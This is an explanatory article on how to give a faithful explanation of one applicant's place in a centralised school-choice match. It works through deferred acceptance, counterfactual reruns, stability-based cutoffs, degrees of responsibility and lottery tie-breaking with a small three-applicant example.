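# Explaining one person's result when an automated allocation depends on everyone's inputs

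## Why is a result that depends on everyone's inputs hard to explain?

School districts, university systems and hospital training programmes often use a computer program to fill places. Families or graduates submit their preferences by a deadline, the program processes them all together, and each applicant later learns where she is going. Some applicants who miss the place they wanted will ask why. An explanation can sound right without being faithful. It is faithful if its statements are true of the process that produced the result, including any statement about what would have happened if something had been different.

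Much of the research on explaining automated decisions developed around an easier case, in which the decision about a person depends on their own data and no one else's.

### From one person's data to everybody's

Suppose a bank's program approves a loan whenever the applicant has at least 2,000 euros a month left after paying her existing debts. It refuses an applicant who has 1,800 euros left. The decision is a function *f*(*x*) of her data *x*, and the bank can explain it briefly by telling her that she would have got the loan with 200 euros more a month. She can check this against her own bank statements. Her neighbour's income does not affect the decision, and neither does whether he applied.

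Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, which *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) defines as the smallest change of input that would alter a model's prediction. Advice on how to get a better result next time is called recourse. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) write recourse as a search for the easiest action *a*, among the changes open to the person, for which *h*(*x* + *a*) = +1, where *h* is the lender's model and +1 means approval. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), counterfactuals have become almost the only method for producing such advice, but they often treat a person's features as independent, although a change in income, for example, will usually change savings too. This difficulty involves only one person's data.

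The loan is this simple only while the bank can lend to everyone who qualifies. Khotanlou and colleagues observe that recourse research generally assumes one person facing one model, and they give lenders with limited capacity as an example where that assumption fails. The important distinction is therefore whether there is enough for everyone who qualifies, and that can differ from one loan decision to another.

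School places usually fall on the wrong side. Once more children want a school than it has seats, the result for child *i* is

*f*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ, *P*₋ᵢ, ≻, *q*)

Here *P*ᵢ is her report, the ranked list of schools that her family submits, and *P*₋ᵢ is everyone else's reports. The symbol ≻ stands for the priorities, the order in which each school must consider applicants, and *q* for the capacities, the number of seats at each school. The function *f* is the rule (economists say "mechanism"), the published procedure that turns these inputs into an allocation. *School Choice*, a survey by Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson (2022), lists the same inputs and notes that the student would need every other student's list and every school's full ranking of applicants to work out where a different list would have placed her.

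The family chooses only one of the four ingredients. Policy sets the priorities. In the scheme Boston used around 2000, children who had a sibling at the school and lived within walking distance came first, followed by other children with a sibling there, other children within walking distance, and then everyone else, with a lottery to break ties. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez stress the difference between priorities and preferences in *School Choice: A Mechanism Design Approach* (2003). A college may prefer some applicants to others, but their model treats a public school as something students consume, with no preferences of its own.

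One applicant's report can change everyone's result even under a simple rule such as serial dictatorship, in which applicants come up in a fixed order and each takes her favourite among the places still free. *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski and Thomas, 2022) gives an example with four applicants and four places, labelled here A to D. The first applicant lists A then B, the second B then C, the third C then D, and the fourth D then A. Everyone gets her first choice. Now suppose the first applicant swaps her two entries. She takes B, so the second applicant takes C, the third takes D, and the fourth gets A. All four results have changed, although the other three applicants' lists stayed the same. An explanation of why the fourth applicant did not get D has to start with the first applicant, a stranger to her, ranking B above A.

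The bank's 2,000-euro figure was in the program before anybody applied. A school starts with a number of seats and an order of applicants, and its cutoff, the lowest priority that is good enough for a seat, is known only after the program has processed everybody.

### The rule most school systems use

Most of what follows concerns a rule called deferred acceptance (DA). In DA, "applying" and "rejecting" refer to steps that a program carries out after families have submitted their lists, which they do only once.

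1. Every applicant applies to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others.
2. Every applicant who has just met a rejection applies to the next school on her list. Each school compares the newcomers with those it already holds, keeps the highest in priority up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who may include someone it was holding a moment ago.
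3. Step 2 repeats until a round passes without a rejection. The provisional places then become final, and an applicant who has run out of schools to apply to remains without a place.

The waiting in step 2 gives the rule its name. Under the older rule of immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism, schools make final admissions in each round, so a child whose first choice rejects her may find her second choice already full of children with lower priority. *Reforms Meet Fairness Concerns in School and College Admissions* (Bonkoungou and Nesterov, 2021) quotes a Chinese parent whose son scored 632 in the college entrance examination. His first choice rejected him, his second and third had no room left, and he repeated his final school year.

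A consortium of medical schools developed DA in the early 1950s to match graduates to hospital training posts, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson recount. The mathematicians Gale and Shapley arrived at it independently in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). They started with college admissions, where a college cannot know how many of its offers applicants will accept, and then considered a version about marriages, which they admitted was make-believe. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez applied the idea to public schools four decades later. Boston, New York, Chicago, Denver and Washington then adopted versions of it, and it places pupils or students at some level of education in Chile, France, Ghana, Hungary, Taiwan, Turkey and many other countries. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, report that most centralised school systems have chosen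 DA. The one exception they name is New Orleans, which used top trading cycles, a rule in which applicants trade their priorities, for a year before it also switched to DA.

Two properties account for much of this success, and both bear on what a district can truthfully tell a family.

The first is stability. An applicant has *justified envy* if she prefers some school to her own and has higher priority there than someone who got in. An allocation is *stable* if nobody has justified envy, no school has an empty seat that an applicant would prefer to her own assignment, and nobody is assigned to a school she finds unacceptable. The term comes from Gale and Shapley's model of college admissions, in which colleges also have preferences. If a college and an applicant prefer each other to what they got, they can make a private deal that upsets the assignment. Where policy sets the priorities,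 the same condition serves as a standard of fairness.

DA always produces a stable allocation. To see why, suppose Dana prefers some school to the one she got. She works down her list from the top, so she must have applied there and been rejected. When that happened, the school was full of applicants with higher priority than hers. It could later replace any of them only with someone of even higher priority, so every seat there ends up with someone ahead of Dana. Gale and Shapley also proved that every applicant does at least as well under DA as under any other stable allocation.

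A rule is *strategy-proof* if no participant can ever do better than by reporting her true preferences, whatever the others report. With priorities and capacities fixed and left out of the notation, *f*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ, *P*₋ᵢ) must be at least as good for *i*, judged by her true preferences *P*ᵢ, as *f*ᵢ(*P*′ᵢ, *P*₋ᵢ) for every other list *P*′ᵢ she might submit. DA is strategy-proof for applicants, but immediate acceptance is not, and Boston's official guide used to advise parents to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance at their "first choice".

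The guarantee has a practical limit. Many districts cap the length of the list, and a family that must leave schools out has to decide tactically which ones to include. New York allowed twelve schools, and about a quarter of students there listed all twelve, according to Bonkoungou and Nesterov. Parents also can't easily see from the rule that it is strategy-proof. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, point out that proving this from the usual step-by-step description takes technical mathematics, so a family can follow every step above and still suspect that an honest list is a mistake.

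### Ana, Ben and Cem

A market with three applicants and three schools is enough to show the trouble. Hill, Park and River have one seat each. The applicants report these lists:

| Applicant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | River | Park | Hill |
| Ben | River | Hill | Park |
| Cem | Hill | River | Park |

The priorities are:

| School | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
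|---|---|---|---|
| River | Cem | Ana | Ben |
| Hill | Ben | Cem | Ana |
| Park | Ana | Ben | Cem |

This is a close variant of an example the economist Alvin Roth published in 1982 and Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez reuse. In that example, the student in Ana's position lists the other contested school second, and the order at the third school is different.

Even this small market has many possible inputs. Each of the three applicants can rank the three schools in six ways, so with priorities and seats fixed there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sets of complete lists. Ana chooses one of her six possible lists, but she does not know which of the 36 combinations Ben and Cem have submitted.

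DA takes four rounds:

| Round | Who applies where | River holds | Hill holds | Park holds | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to River, Cem to Hill | Ana | Cem | nobody | Ben |
| 2 | Ben to Hill | Ana | Ben | nobody | Cem |
| 3 | Cem to River | Cem | Ben | nobody | Ana |
| 4 | Ana to Park | Cem | Ben | Ana | nobody |

Ana goes to Park, Ben to Hill and Cem to River. Everyone has a second choice.

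We can check stability by hand by looking at the one school each applicant would have preferred. Ana and Ben would both rather have River, but Cem holds the seat and ranks above both of them there. Cem would rather have Hill, but Ben ranks first there. All the seats are full and everyone finds all three schools acceptable, so the allocation is stable.

This allocation is also the only stable one. DA can also be run with schools making the offers, and here that version finishes in one round, with River making an offer to Cem, Hill to Ben and Park to Ana. Each student has exactly one offer, so nobody turns anything down, and the allocation is the same as before. Gale and Shapley noted that the two versions produce the same assignment only when there is a single stable one. A district that insists on stability therefore has to send Ana to Park, whichever procedure it uses.

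### The chain that came back

Describing who displaced whom in the table takes some care. DA gives the same allocation whatever order the applications come in, a 1981 result that Gonczarowski and colleagues cite, so the program can take the applicants one at a time. If Ben applies first, then Cem, then Ana, River holds Ben and Hill holds Cem, which gives both their first choice. Ana then applies to River and displaces Ben. Ben applies to Hill and displaces Cem, and Cem applies to River and displaces Ana, who moves on to Park.

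If Ana goes first instead, followed by Ben and then Cem, River tentatively accepts Ana. Ben tries River, is rejected, and gets a place at Hill. Cem tries Hill, is rejected, and takes Ana's place at River. Ben never displaces Cem from Hill in this run, because Cem never had a place there. So "Ben displaced Cem" is true of one run and false of the other, even though the inputs and the allocation are identical. In both runs, River rejects Ben and Ana, and Hill rejects Cem. An explanation based on these rejections still holds if the processing order changes, but one based on who displaced whom may not.

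In either run, the problem starts with Ana's application to River. If she had left River off her list and put Park first, all three would have applied to different schools in round 1 and the program would have stopped there, with Ana at Park, Ben at River and Cem at Hill. Ana's place would have been the same, and Ben and Cem would have gotten their first choices. Applying to River didn't help her because the rejections it caused ended with Cem at River, where he has priority over her.

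The district could not have used that kinder allocation without breaking its promise about priorities. Given the list Ana actually submitted, she would justifiably envy Ben his seat at River, because she has higher priority there. But if the district granted her claim to the seat, it would start a chain of reassignments that ends with her losing the seat again. Troyan, Delacrétaz and Kloosterman (2020) describe claims of this kind. Kesten (2010), in *School Choice with Consent*, drew attention to priorities that don't affect their holder's own placement but can greatly harm other students, and proposed a rule that lets students waive them.

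Under DA, an applicant can change other people's places without changing her own, which is impossible under top trading cycles. Gonczarowski and Thomas measure how complex one applicant's effect on the whole allocation can be by counting the bits needed to describe what every list she could submit would do. With *n* applicants and *n* schools, the description takes roughly *n* bits under serial dictatorship, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under DA it can take roughly *n*², which is about as long as writing out everyone else's lists in full. These are worst cases, and an actual city may need a shorter description, but they mean that no general shorthand exists for the consequences of one report under DA.

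The same paper is more encouraging for someone in Ana's position. Describing how one applicant's list affects her own place, or the place of one other named applicant, takes only about *n* bits. The part that concerns one child may therefore be short enough to explain even when the full set of effects is not. Someone still has to pick out that part, and the district, unlike Ana, has all the lists.

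Ana ranked River first, but her letter assigns her to Park. She had a stronger claim to River than Ben, the only other applicant who ranked it first, and the boy who got the River seat would have preferred Hill. She can't tell from the letter why she didn't get River.

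## What would have had to be different for this person to get the seat?

Suppose Ana's parents call the district, and a clerk tells them that two children put River first and River has only one seat. Both facts are correct. But if Ben had put Hill first, Hill would have taken him and turned Cem away, Cem would have applied to River, and Ana would still have ended up at Park. Most parents would accept the clerk's facts as the reason, and would probably conclude, wrongly, that Ana would be at River if Ben had put some other school first.

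The clerk's answer is plausible but not faithful, in the terms of *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The paper is about language-processing models and uses "plausible" to mean convincing to people. It suggests that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly assumes that the attached reasons are the ones the model used. It also argues that asking people whether an explanation looks right can't settle whether it is faithful, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model.

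It is better to change an input and run the system again. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with ten language models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review, edited it as little as possible to flip its own verdict, and then classified the edited version. An edit counted as faithful if the second verdict differed from the first. The share of faithful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers had the models identify the key reasons first and then edit those, the edits came closer to the passages that human annotators had marked, but fewer of them were faithful.

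Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that explanations of neural models can be strictly faithful, since an explanation always simplifies, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degrees. A school district has an easier job, because anyone with all the inputs can rerun deferred acceptance (DA) exactly and check whether a single what-if statement is true or false. How much of the process a handful of such statements covers is still a matter of degree.

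### All other variables

Counterfactuals entered the debate on automated decisions largely through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They were writing about European data protection law and wanted a kind of explanation that a company could give without disclosing how its model works. They thought a counterfactual should help someone refused a loan to understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

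A counterfactual, as they define it, is a statement of what the system would have returned if certain variables had been different "and all other variables had remained constant". They call the world with the smallest such change the closest possible world, but they thought several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the closest one alone.

For the loan, "all other variables" means the applicant's age, savings and so on, but for Ana it includes two other children's lists, three priority orders and the number of seats at three schools. It's also unclear which possible world is closest, because there is no common scale for comparing an extra seat at River, a swap between Ana and Cem in River's priority order, and Ben moving to another town. Someone would have to choose a scale before a program could search for the smallest change, and that choice would largely determine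 the answer.

### Ten reruns for Ana

We can instead change one input at a time. Each row of the table shows one change and the result of rerunning DA with the other inputs unchanged.

| What changes | Ana | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana submits any other complete list | Park | River or Hill | Hill or River |
| Ana ranks above Cem at River | River | Hill | Park |
| Cem ranks above Ben at Hill | River | Park | Hill |
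| River has two seats | River | River | Hill |
| Hill has two seats | River | Hill | Hill |
| Ben does not take part | River | – | Hill |
| Cem does not take part | River | Hill | – |
| Ben lists River, Park, Hill | River | Park | Hill |
| Ben lists Hill, River, Park | Park | Hill | River |
| Cem lists Hill, Park, River | River | Hill | Park |

Ana could not have gotten into River by changing her own ranking, because under DA the schools open to her depend on everything except her own list. Nearly every other change in the table would have gotten her the seat.

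Ana would have had River without Ben, even though he ranks below her there and didn't get the seat himself. He matters because he has first priority at Hill, the school Ana ranked last. If he wants the seat at Hill, Cem can't have it, and Cem's next choice is River. Ben's own wish for River makes no difference. Of the five other complete lists he could have submitted, Ana would get River under the three that put Park above Hill and stay at Park under the two that start with Hill.

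Ana's parents would be even less likely to think of the two changes at Hill. Ana would get into River if Hill had a second seat, or if Cem and Ben swapped places in Hill's priority order, with nothing changed about River or Ana.

All these statements are true, but they suggest different culprits. Some suggest blaming the policy that ranks Cem above Ana at River, or whoever decided how many seats River has. Others suggest blaming Cem, who has the seat, or Ben, who only asked for schools he wanted. We can't divide the blame into shares, because Ana would have got the seat if either Ben or Cem alone had been absent. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that what people choose as a cause depends on what they consider normal. A family that takes River's size for granted may well blame Cem, while a family that remembers River losing a classroom last year may blame the district.

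### What else is allowed to change

Without Ben, Ana would have gotten the seat, but only because Cem had put Hill first. If Cem had put River first, he would have taken the seat with or without Ben. A second seat at River would have guaranteed Ana a place whatever Ben and Cem listed, because she is second in priority there.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes this difference as one between weak and strong validity. A counterfactual is weakly valid if the change alters the decision while the other inputs stay as they were, and strongly valid if it does so whatever the other inputs are. If only Ben's and Cem's lists can vary, three changes are strongly valid: the second seat at River, a higher priority for Ana than for Cem, and Cem's absence. Ben's absence is only weakly valid, because it works for just four of Cem's six possible lists.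 Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can always find a strongly valid set of changes, so a district that insisted on strongly valid explanations would sometimes have none to give.

People tend to assume the strong version anyway. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant who has $4,000 in her account and learns that she would need $14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and that a larger balance would also be enough. With a complex model, either assumption can be false. The paper proposes that the provider attach a card stating the conditions under which the counterfactual holds. Ana's card might read: "With a second seat at River you would have got in, whatever the other children had listed.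 Without Ben you would have got in as long as Cem had not put River first."

Gonczarowski and Thomas note that under DA, an extra applicant can only make the others worse off. So if Ana gets River when Ben withdraws, further withdrawals can't take it away from her.

Holding everyone else's data fixed can also make a result look more secure than it is. In *Local Stability of Rankings*, Campbell and Moskovitch (2026) describe a fictitious university that falls from first place to third if it has four fewer publications in one field, while its rivals' numbers stay the same. They call this a best-case analysis because uncertainty about the rivals would often make the ranking less stable.

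When priorities change, it also matters whether the change came after families submitted their lists or they knew about it beforehand. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (Li and Mourifié, 2025) deals with this issue in Chile, where university programmes typically put 60 to 80 per cent of the weight on entrance exams and the rest on school grades. Men generally score higher on most of the exams and women tend to have better grades, so the paper examines how shifting weight towards grades would affect the number of women in science and engineering.

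When list length is limited, students may leave out programmes that seem beyond their reach, so a list written under the old weights doesn't fully show what a student would want under the new ones. Li and Mourifié inferred what they could about the underlying preferences and calculated upper and lower bounds on the result. That is the right approach for forecasting a policy's effects. Ana is asking about a past result, so the table uses the lists as submitted, and the district should tell her that.

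### Four tests

An explanation of a joint result should pass four tests:

1. Is every statement in it true when someone reruns the rule, including the what-ifs?
2. Does it specify which inputs stay as they were?
3. Do the facts in it, together with the rule, leave only one possible result?
4. Can the person who receives it check it?

The two facts in the clerk's answer are true, but the answer fails the first test as soon as Ana's parents draw the obvious what-if from it. It also fails the third, because the same two facts would be true if the district used immediate acceptance, and with these lists Ana would then have got River for good in the first round. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a similar check from machine learning. A method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same explanation after someone replaces the model's learned numbers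 with random ones.

"Without Ben you would have got River" is a better explanation. It passes the first test, and it also passes the second if the district adds that the other lists, the priorities and the seats stay the same. But it doesn't explain why Ana missed River when Ben took part. To understand that, she needs to know that Cem has first priority at River and listed it straight after Hill, and that Ben has first priority at Hill and prefers it to Park. With one seat at each school, those facts rule out River for her. She gets Park instead because she has first priority there.

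This fuller answer has difficulty meeting the fourth test because Ana can't see either boy's list. The loan applicant only had to look at her own bank statement, but Ana would have to trust the district or have some outside way to check.

### When no single applicant made the difference

One withdrawal is enough to change Ana's result in her market, but it usually isn't enough at a popular school. Suppose Ella is 51st in priority at a school with ten seats, and the fifty applicants ahead of her all want only that school. If any one of them withdraws, she still doesn't get a seat. By the simple what-if test, none of the fifty made a difference, even though together they kept her out.

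Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the same puzzle in voting. A candidate wins 11–0, and no single vote was decisive. Their solution, leaving out some technical conditions, is to count *A* as a cause of *B* if *B* would depend on *A* after some other facts had changed. The degree of responsibility is then

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make *A* decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch before the result hangs on one vote, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election each winning vote is already decisive, *k* is 0, and the degree is 1.

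If forty of the fifty applicants ahead of Ella withdrew, the remaining ten would exactly fill the seats, and one more withdrawal would let her in. So *k* is 40, and each of the fifty has degree 1/41. In general, with *m* applicants ahead and *q* seats, *k* is *m* − *q* as long as *m* is at least *q*. The number 41 is probably more useful to Ella than the fraction, because it is how many people would have had to drop out for her to get a seat.

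The calculation gives the same 1/41 to the applicant at the top of the priority order and to the one in 50th place, who didn't get a seat either. Whether that is reasonable depends on which facts the model includes. Chockler and Halpern use an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. A model that records only who threw counts both as causes of the broken bottle. If it also records whose rock hit, only Suzy is a cause. Similarly, a model that records who occupied the ten seats would no longer count the forty applicants who missed out as causes. It would still count Ben, because Ana's result depends on him without any other changes. He and Cem each have degree 1, so these degrees are not shares of a whole.

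*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a different definition. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it belongs to some group whose choices guarantee that outcome, and the choices of the group's other members alone would not. Ben's and Cem's lists together keep Ana out of River whatever she submits, and neither list does so alone, so this definition also makes the two boys responsible. Any group that guarantees this outcome would still do so without Ana's list, so by this definition she isn't responsible for missing River.

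None of this makes Ben guilty of anything. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of the degree of responsibility, and they define a separate degree of blame that accounts for what the person knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one has the only rifle with live bullets. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Ben had not seen the other lists when he submitted his own.

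### How long a complete answer would be

With only three children, we can work out how every combination of Ben's and Cem's lists would affect Ana's result. If her own list, the priorities and the seats stay the same, she loses River when Cem puts it first, or when Cem puts it second and Ben prefers Cem's first choice to Cem's third. There are 36 possible combinations of the boys' complete lists, and she gets River in the remaining 18.

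Gonczarowski and Thomas's bounds suggest that such an account soon becomes unmanageable in a larger market. Under serial dictatorship, one applicant's effect on the whole allocation has a short description, of about *n* bits, because the changes form a chain in which each person who loses a place moves to one particular fallback. Storing two schools for each applicant is therefore enough.

DA has no such shortcut in general, and neither does top trading cycles (TTC). Both can need about *n*² bits, which is about a million for a thousand applicants and a thousand schools. Under TTC, one applicant's choice can change the order of later trades, which can affect everyone still waiting.

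Ana instead wants to know how each of the others could have changed her place. The description is short for any one of them, but Gonczarowski and Thomas prove that describing this for all of them at once can take about *n*² bits, even under serial dictatorship.

The proof uses a queue, which we can picture with 201 people. The first hundred each take a different school. The next hundred each have a different favourite, followed by their own selection of the first group's schools, and finally the school that the last person in the queue wants. Normally everyone gets their first choice. But if someone in the first group takes the favourite of someone in the second, the second person takes the school this frees if it is on her list, and otherwise takes the last person's school. So the last person's place depends on whether the freed school is on that list. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible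 pairs of school and list, each with its own yes or no, and a complete account has to include them all.

Real lists may have more pattern than this worst case, but a district can't count on fitting every what-if into a letter, so someone has to choose which to include. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that no procedure can pick out the one counterfactual a person needs to contest a decision, and proposes that the person question the system repeatedly instead. It concedes that people may not know what evidence to look for. Ana, for example, would be unlikely to ask about a second seat at Hill.

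Ana's questions could also expose the other children's lists. Suppose the district confirms that she would have got River without Ben. If she knows the priorities and that everyone submitted a complete list, this one answer about Ben lets her work out where Cem ranked River. He can't have put it first, because then he would have taken the seat even without Ben. He can't have put it last, because then he would never have needed it, so he must have ranked it second.

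## When is "others had higher priority" a sufficient explanation?

A district can give Ana a much shorter answer without revealing anyone's list: River had one seat, the applicant who got it ranks first in priority there, and Ana ranks second. Under a stable rule, an answer of this kind can contain everything an applicant needs to work out her own result.

### Why cutoffs are enough

The answer "others had higher priority" depends on River's cutoff, which is the lowest priority among the applicants it admitted. If a school has an empty seat, it has no cutoff, and every applicant counts as meeting it. Azevedo and Leshno (2016), in *A Supply and Demand Framework for Two-Sided Matching Markets*, show that stable allocations correspond exactly to cutoffs that balance the demand for each school with its seats. In any stable allocation, each applicant gets her favourite among the schools whose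 cutoff she meets.

In a stable allocation, each applicant gets a school she likes at least as much as any other whose cutoff she meets. She meets the cutoff at her own school because she is one of the people it admitted. If she also met the cutoff at a school she likes better, that school would either have an empty seat or have admitted someone with lower priority than hers. Stability rules out both, since the first would be a wasted seat and the second would give her justified envy.

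In Ana's market each school has one seat, so the cutoff is simply the priority of whoever got it:

| School | Cutoff | Ana's place | Ben's place | Cem's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hill | 1st | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Park | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

Ana meets the cutoff only at Park, Ben only at Hill and Cem only at River. Ana can work out her own result from the first three columns without running deferred acceptance (DA) or seeing Ben's or Cem's list.

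Boston's school officials valued this when they compared DA with top trading cycles in 2005. Gonczarowski and Thomas quote them as writing that under DA, students get their highest choice among the schools "for which they have high enough priority". The argument depends on stability, so it fails for rules that sometimes give a seat to someone with lower priority.

### How short the message can be

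Gonczarowski and Thomas also calculate how long a public notice must be for every applicant to learn her own result from it. For each school, the notice identifies the last applicant admitted or indicates that the school isn't full. In a city with 500 schools and 70,000 applicants, identifying one applicant takes 17 bits, so the whole notice takes 500 × 17 = 8,500 bits, or about one kilobyte. That is roughly an eighth of a bit per applicant, whereas a list of everyone's placement would take 9 bits per applicant, or 630,000 bits in all.

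A notice this short can inform 70,000 people because each of them already has her own list and knows her priority at each school. Suppose two schools have 1,000 seats each and all 2,000 applicants prefer the same one. An applicant who doesn't know her priority has to be told whether she is in the higher-priority half, which takes one bit of information per applicant. A district that publishes cutoffs should therefore also tell each family their child's priority at each school.

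The notice can't be much shorter, either. For example, there might be 500 one-seat schools and one large school with 500 seats. Each one-seat school has a first-priority applicant, who may prefer either it or the large school, and a second applicant, who gets the seat only if the first doesn't want it. The second applicants need answers to 500 unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a notice that answers them all must contain at least 500 bits.

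### Where the bar comes from

The cutoff answer does well on the third of the four tests because the cutoffs, together with Ana's list and her priorities, leave only one possible result. But unlike the bank's 2,000-euro threshold, the cutoffs depend on everyone's reports.

Ana learns from River's cutoff that the applicant in first place there had higher priority than she did. She doesn't learn why he ended up at River when he preferred Hill. The answer also leaves out Ben, whose list helped determine the cutoff. If Ben had ranked Park above Hill, the cutoffs at all three schools would have dropped from first place to second.

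Azevedo and Leshno (2011), in a draft under the same title, have an example in which the numbers behind the bar are easy to follow. Half the applicants prefer college 1 and half prefer college 2. Each college gives every applicant a score, and the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. College 1 has places for a quarter of all applicants, and college 2 for half. If the cutoffs are *P*₁ and *P*₂, college 1 attracts the applicants who prefer it and meet its cutoff, plus those who prefer college 2, miss the cutoff there and meet the one at college 1. The same goes for college 2 the other way round. Setting demand equal to places gives

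½(1 − *P*₁) + ½*P*₂(1 − *P*₁) = ¼

½(1 − *P*₂) + ½*P*₁(1 − *P*₂) = ½

and the solution is *P*₁ ≈ 0.640 and *P*₂ ≈ 0.390.

An applicant who puts college 2 first and scores 0.35 there can truthfully be told that she missed the cutoff by 0.04. But if college 1, like college 2, had had places for half the applicants, everyone would have got their first choice. She missed college 2 because college 1 was too small, and she couldn't learn that from the cutoff.

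A cutoff also doesn't always show that a slightly higher priority would have got someone in, though people are likely to read it that way. It's true for Ana, who would get River if she ranked above Cem there, but it would be false if River's order were Cem, Ben, Ana and everything else stayed the same. River would then take Ben and reject Ana, Hill would take Cem, and Ana would go to Park. The district would tell her that the last applicant admitted to River was in second place and she was in third. She would conclude that she'd have got the seat if she had ranked above Ben. But ranking her above Ben gives us the original market, in which she also ends up at Park. She would meet the old cutoff of second place, but Ben would move to Hill and Cem would return to River, which would raise the cutoff to first place.

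So the cutoff answer can be true and sufficient but still fail the first test if the recipient reads the cutoff as a fixed threshold. It can similarly mislead her about what she would have received if she had submitted a different list.

### When the priority is a lottery number

"Others had higher priority" often wrongly suggests that somebody decided those others had a better claim. Many school districts, like Boston, use a lottery to break ties within broad priority groups, and if the cutoff falls inside a group, applicants in that group are admitted by lottery number. An honest answer might be: "River admitted every applicant with a sibling there and, among the rest, those with lottery numbers up to 0.31. You have no sibling there and your number was 0.62."

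The rest of the district's explanation should depend on how it draws the numbers. New York uses single tie-breaking, which gives each applicant one number that counts at every school. Chile's school system uses multiple tie-breaking, which gives each applicant a separate number for each school. Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026), in *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, simulated both systems. For New York they had only aggregate data on 70,807 applicants, so they generated lists that roughly matched the published totals. Among the tenth of applicants with the best numbers, 71.8 per cent got their first choice and 1.5 per cent got no place. Among the tenth with the worst numbers, 13.3 per cent got their first choice and 44.1 per cent got no place. In Chile the share who got their first choice fell by only 16 percentage points from the luckiest tenth to the unluckiest, with luck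 measured by an applicant's best draw among her top five choices.

A New York family whose child missed every school on their list may need to hear only that the child's lottery number was bad, while a Chilean family would need the number and cutoff for each school that rejected their child.

The difference is greater if the lottery is the only priority. As *Credibility in school choice* (2026) points out, DA with one common lottery is then the same as serial dictatorship. The explanation becomes "River was full when your turn came". Nobody behind Ana in the order can have affected her result. The what-if that failed above is also always true, because if we move her to just before the person who took River's last seat, everyone ahead of her chooses as before and the seat is still there. With separate lotteries, neither holds. The priorities in Ana's market could have come from three separate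 draws, and Ben made the difference to her result even though he ranks below her at River.

If the priorities had come from draws, the result would also be awkward to defend, because the only objection to the kinder allocation, in which Ben and Cem swap places, would be that Ana beat Ben in River's lottery. Che and colleagues show that DA with random tie-breaking can leave improvements like this unused, even though they would violate none of the priorities that policy actually sets. They also prove that no strategy-proof rule can make some applicants better off than DA with the same tie-breaking without making others worse off. A district could reasonably defend refusing the swap on those grounds, but that would be a defense of the rule and its incentives, and would have little to do with Ana's "higher priority" over Ben.

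Single tie-breaking has an advantage besides making results simpler to explain. In the Chilean simulation, which used the lists families actually submitted, it raised the share of applicants who got their first choice from 53.9 to 56.1 per cent. But it also raised the share left without a place by 0.4 percentage points, and it concentrates bad luck on the same children.

New York now shows families their lottery number before they apply. *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (2026) reports that an official tool uses this number to predict their chances at each school. Families therefore have part of the explanation before they get a result. In 2026, Chile instead replaced the random draws with numbers that a fixed formula computes from the student's ID and the programme's identifier, but kept the same assignment procedure.

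### Why size matters

Much of the trouble with cutoffs arises because Ana's market has only three people. In the city with 70,000 applicants, a school has 140 seats on average. If it admits one more applicant from above the cutoff, it has to drop the admitted applicant with the lowest priority, and the cutoff moves up by about one place. The dropped applicant goes on to another school and may move its cutoff by a place as well. These shifts matter to hardly anyone except applicants right at the cutoff.

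Azevedo and Leshno make this precise by replacing the finite set of applicants with a continuous mass, in which no single person can move a cutoff. They show that such a market typically has only one stable allocation. If the number of colleges stays fixed and the number of applicants grows, the cutoffs in finite markets approach those of the continuous one. With applicants drawn at random, the probability that a cutoff is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially as the market grows. When they drew 1,000 random applicants for the two-college example, the cutoffs were already close to 0.640 and 0.390.

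In a market like this, an applicant can treat a cutoff much as a shopper treats a price. The shopper's own purchase doesn't noticeably change the price, and "you couldn't afford it" is a reasonable explanation for why she didn't buy the item. Azevedo and Leshno use the word "afford" too, but they warn that cutoffs aren't prices. The ratio of two prices shows how much of one good a buyer would give up for another. Cutoffs don't show this, because the allocation depends only on how people rank the schools.

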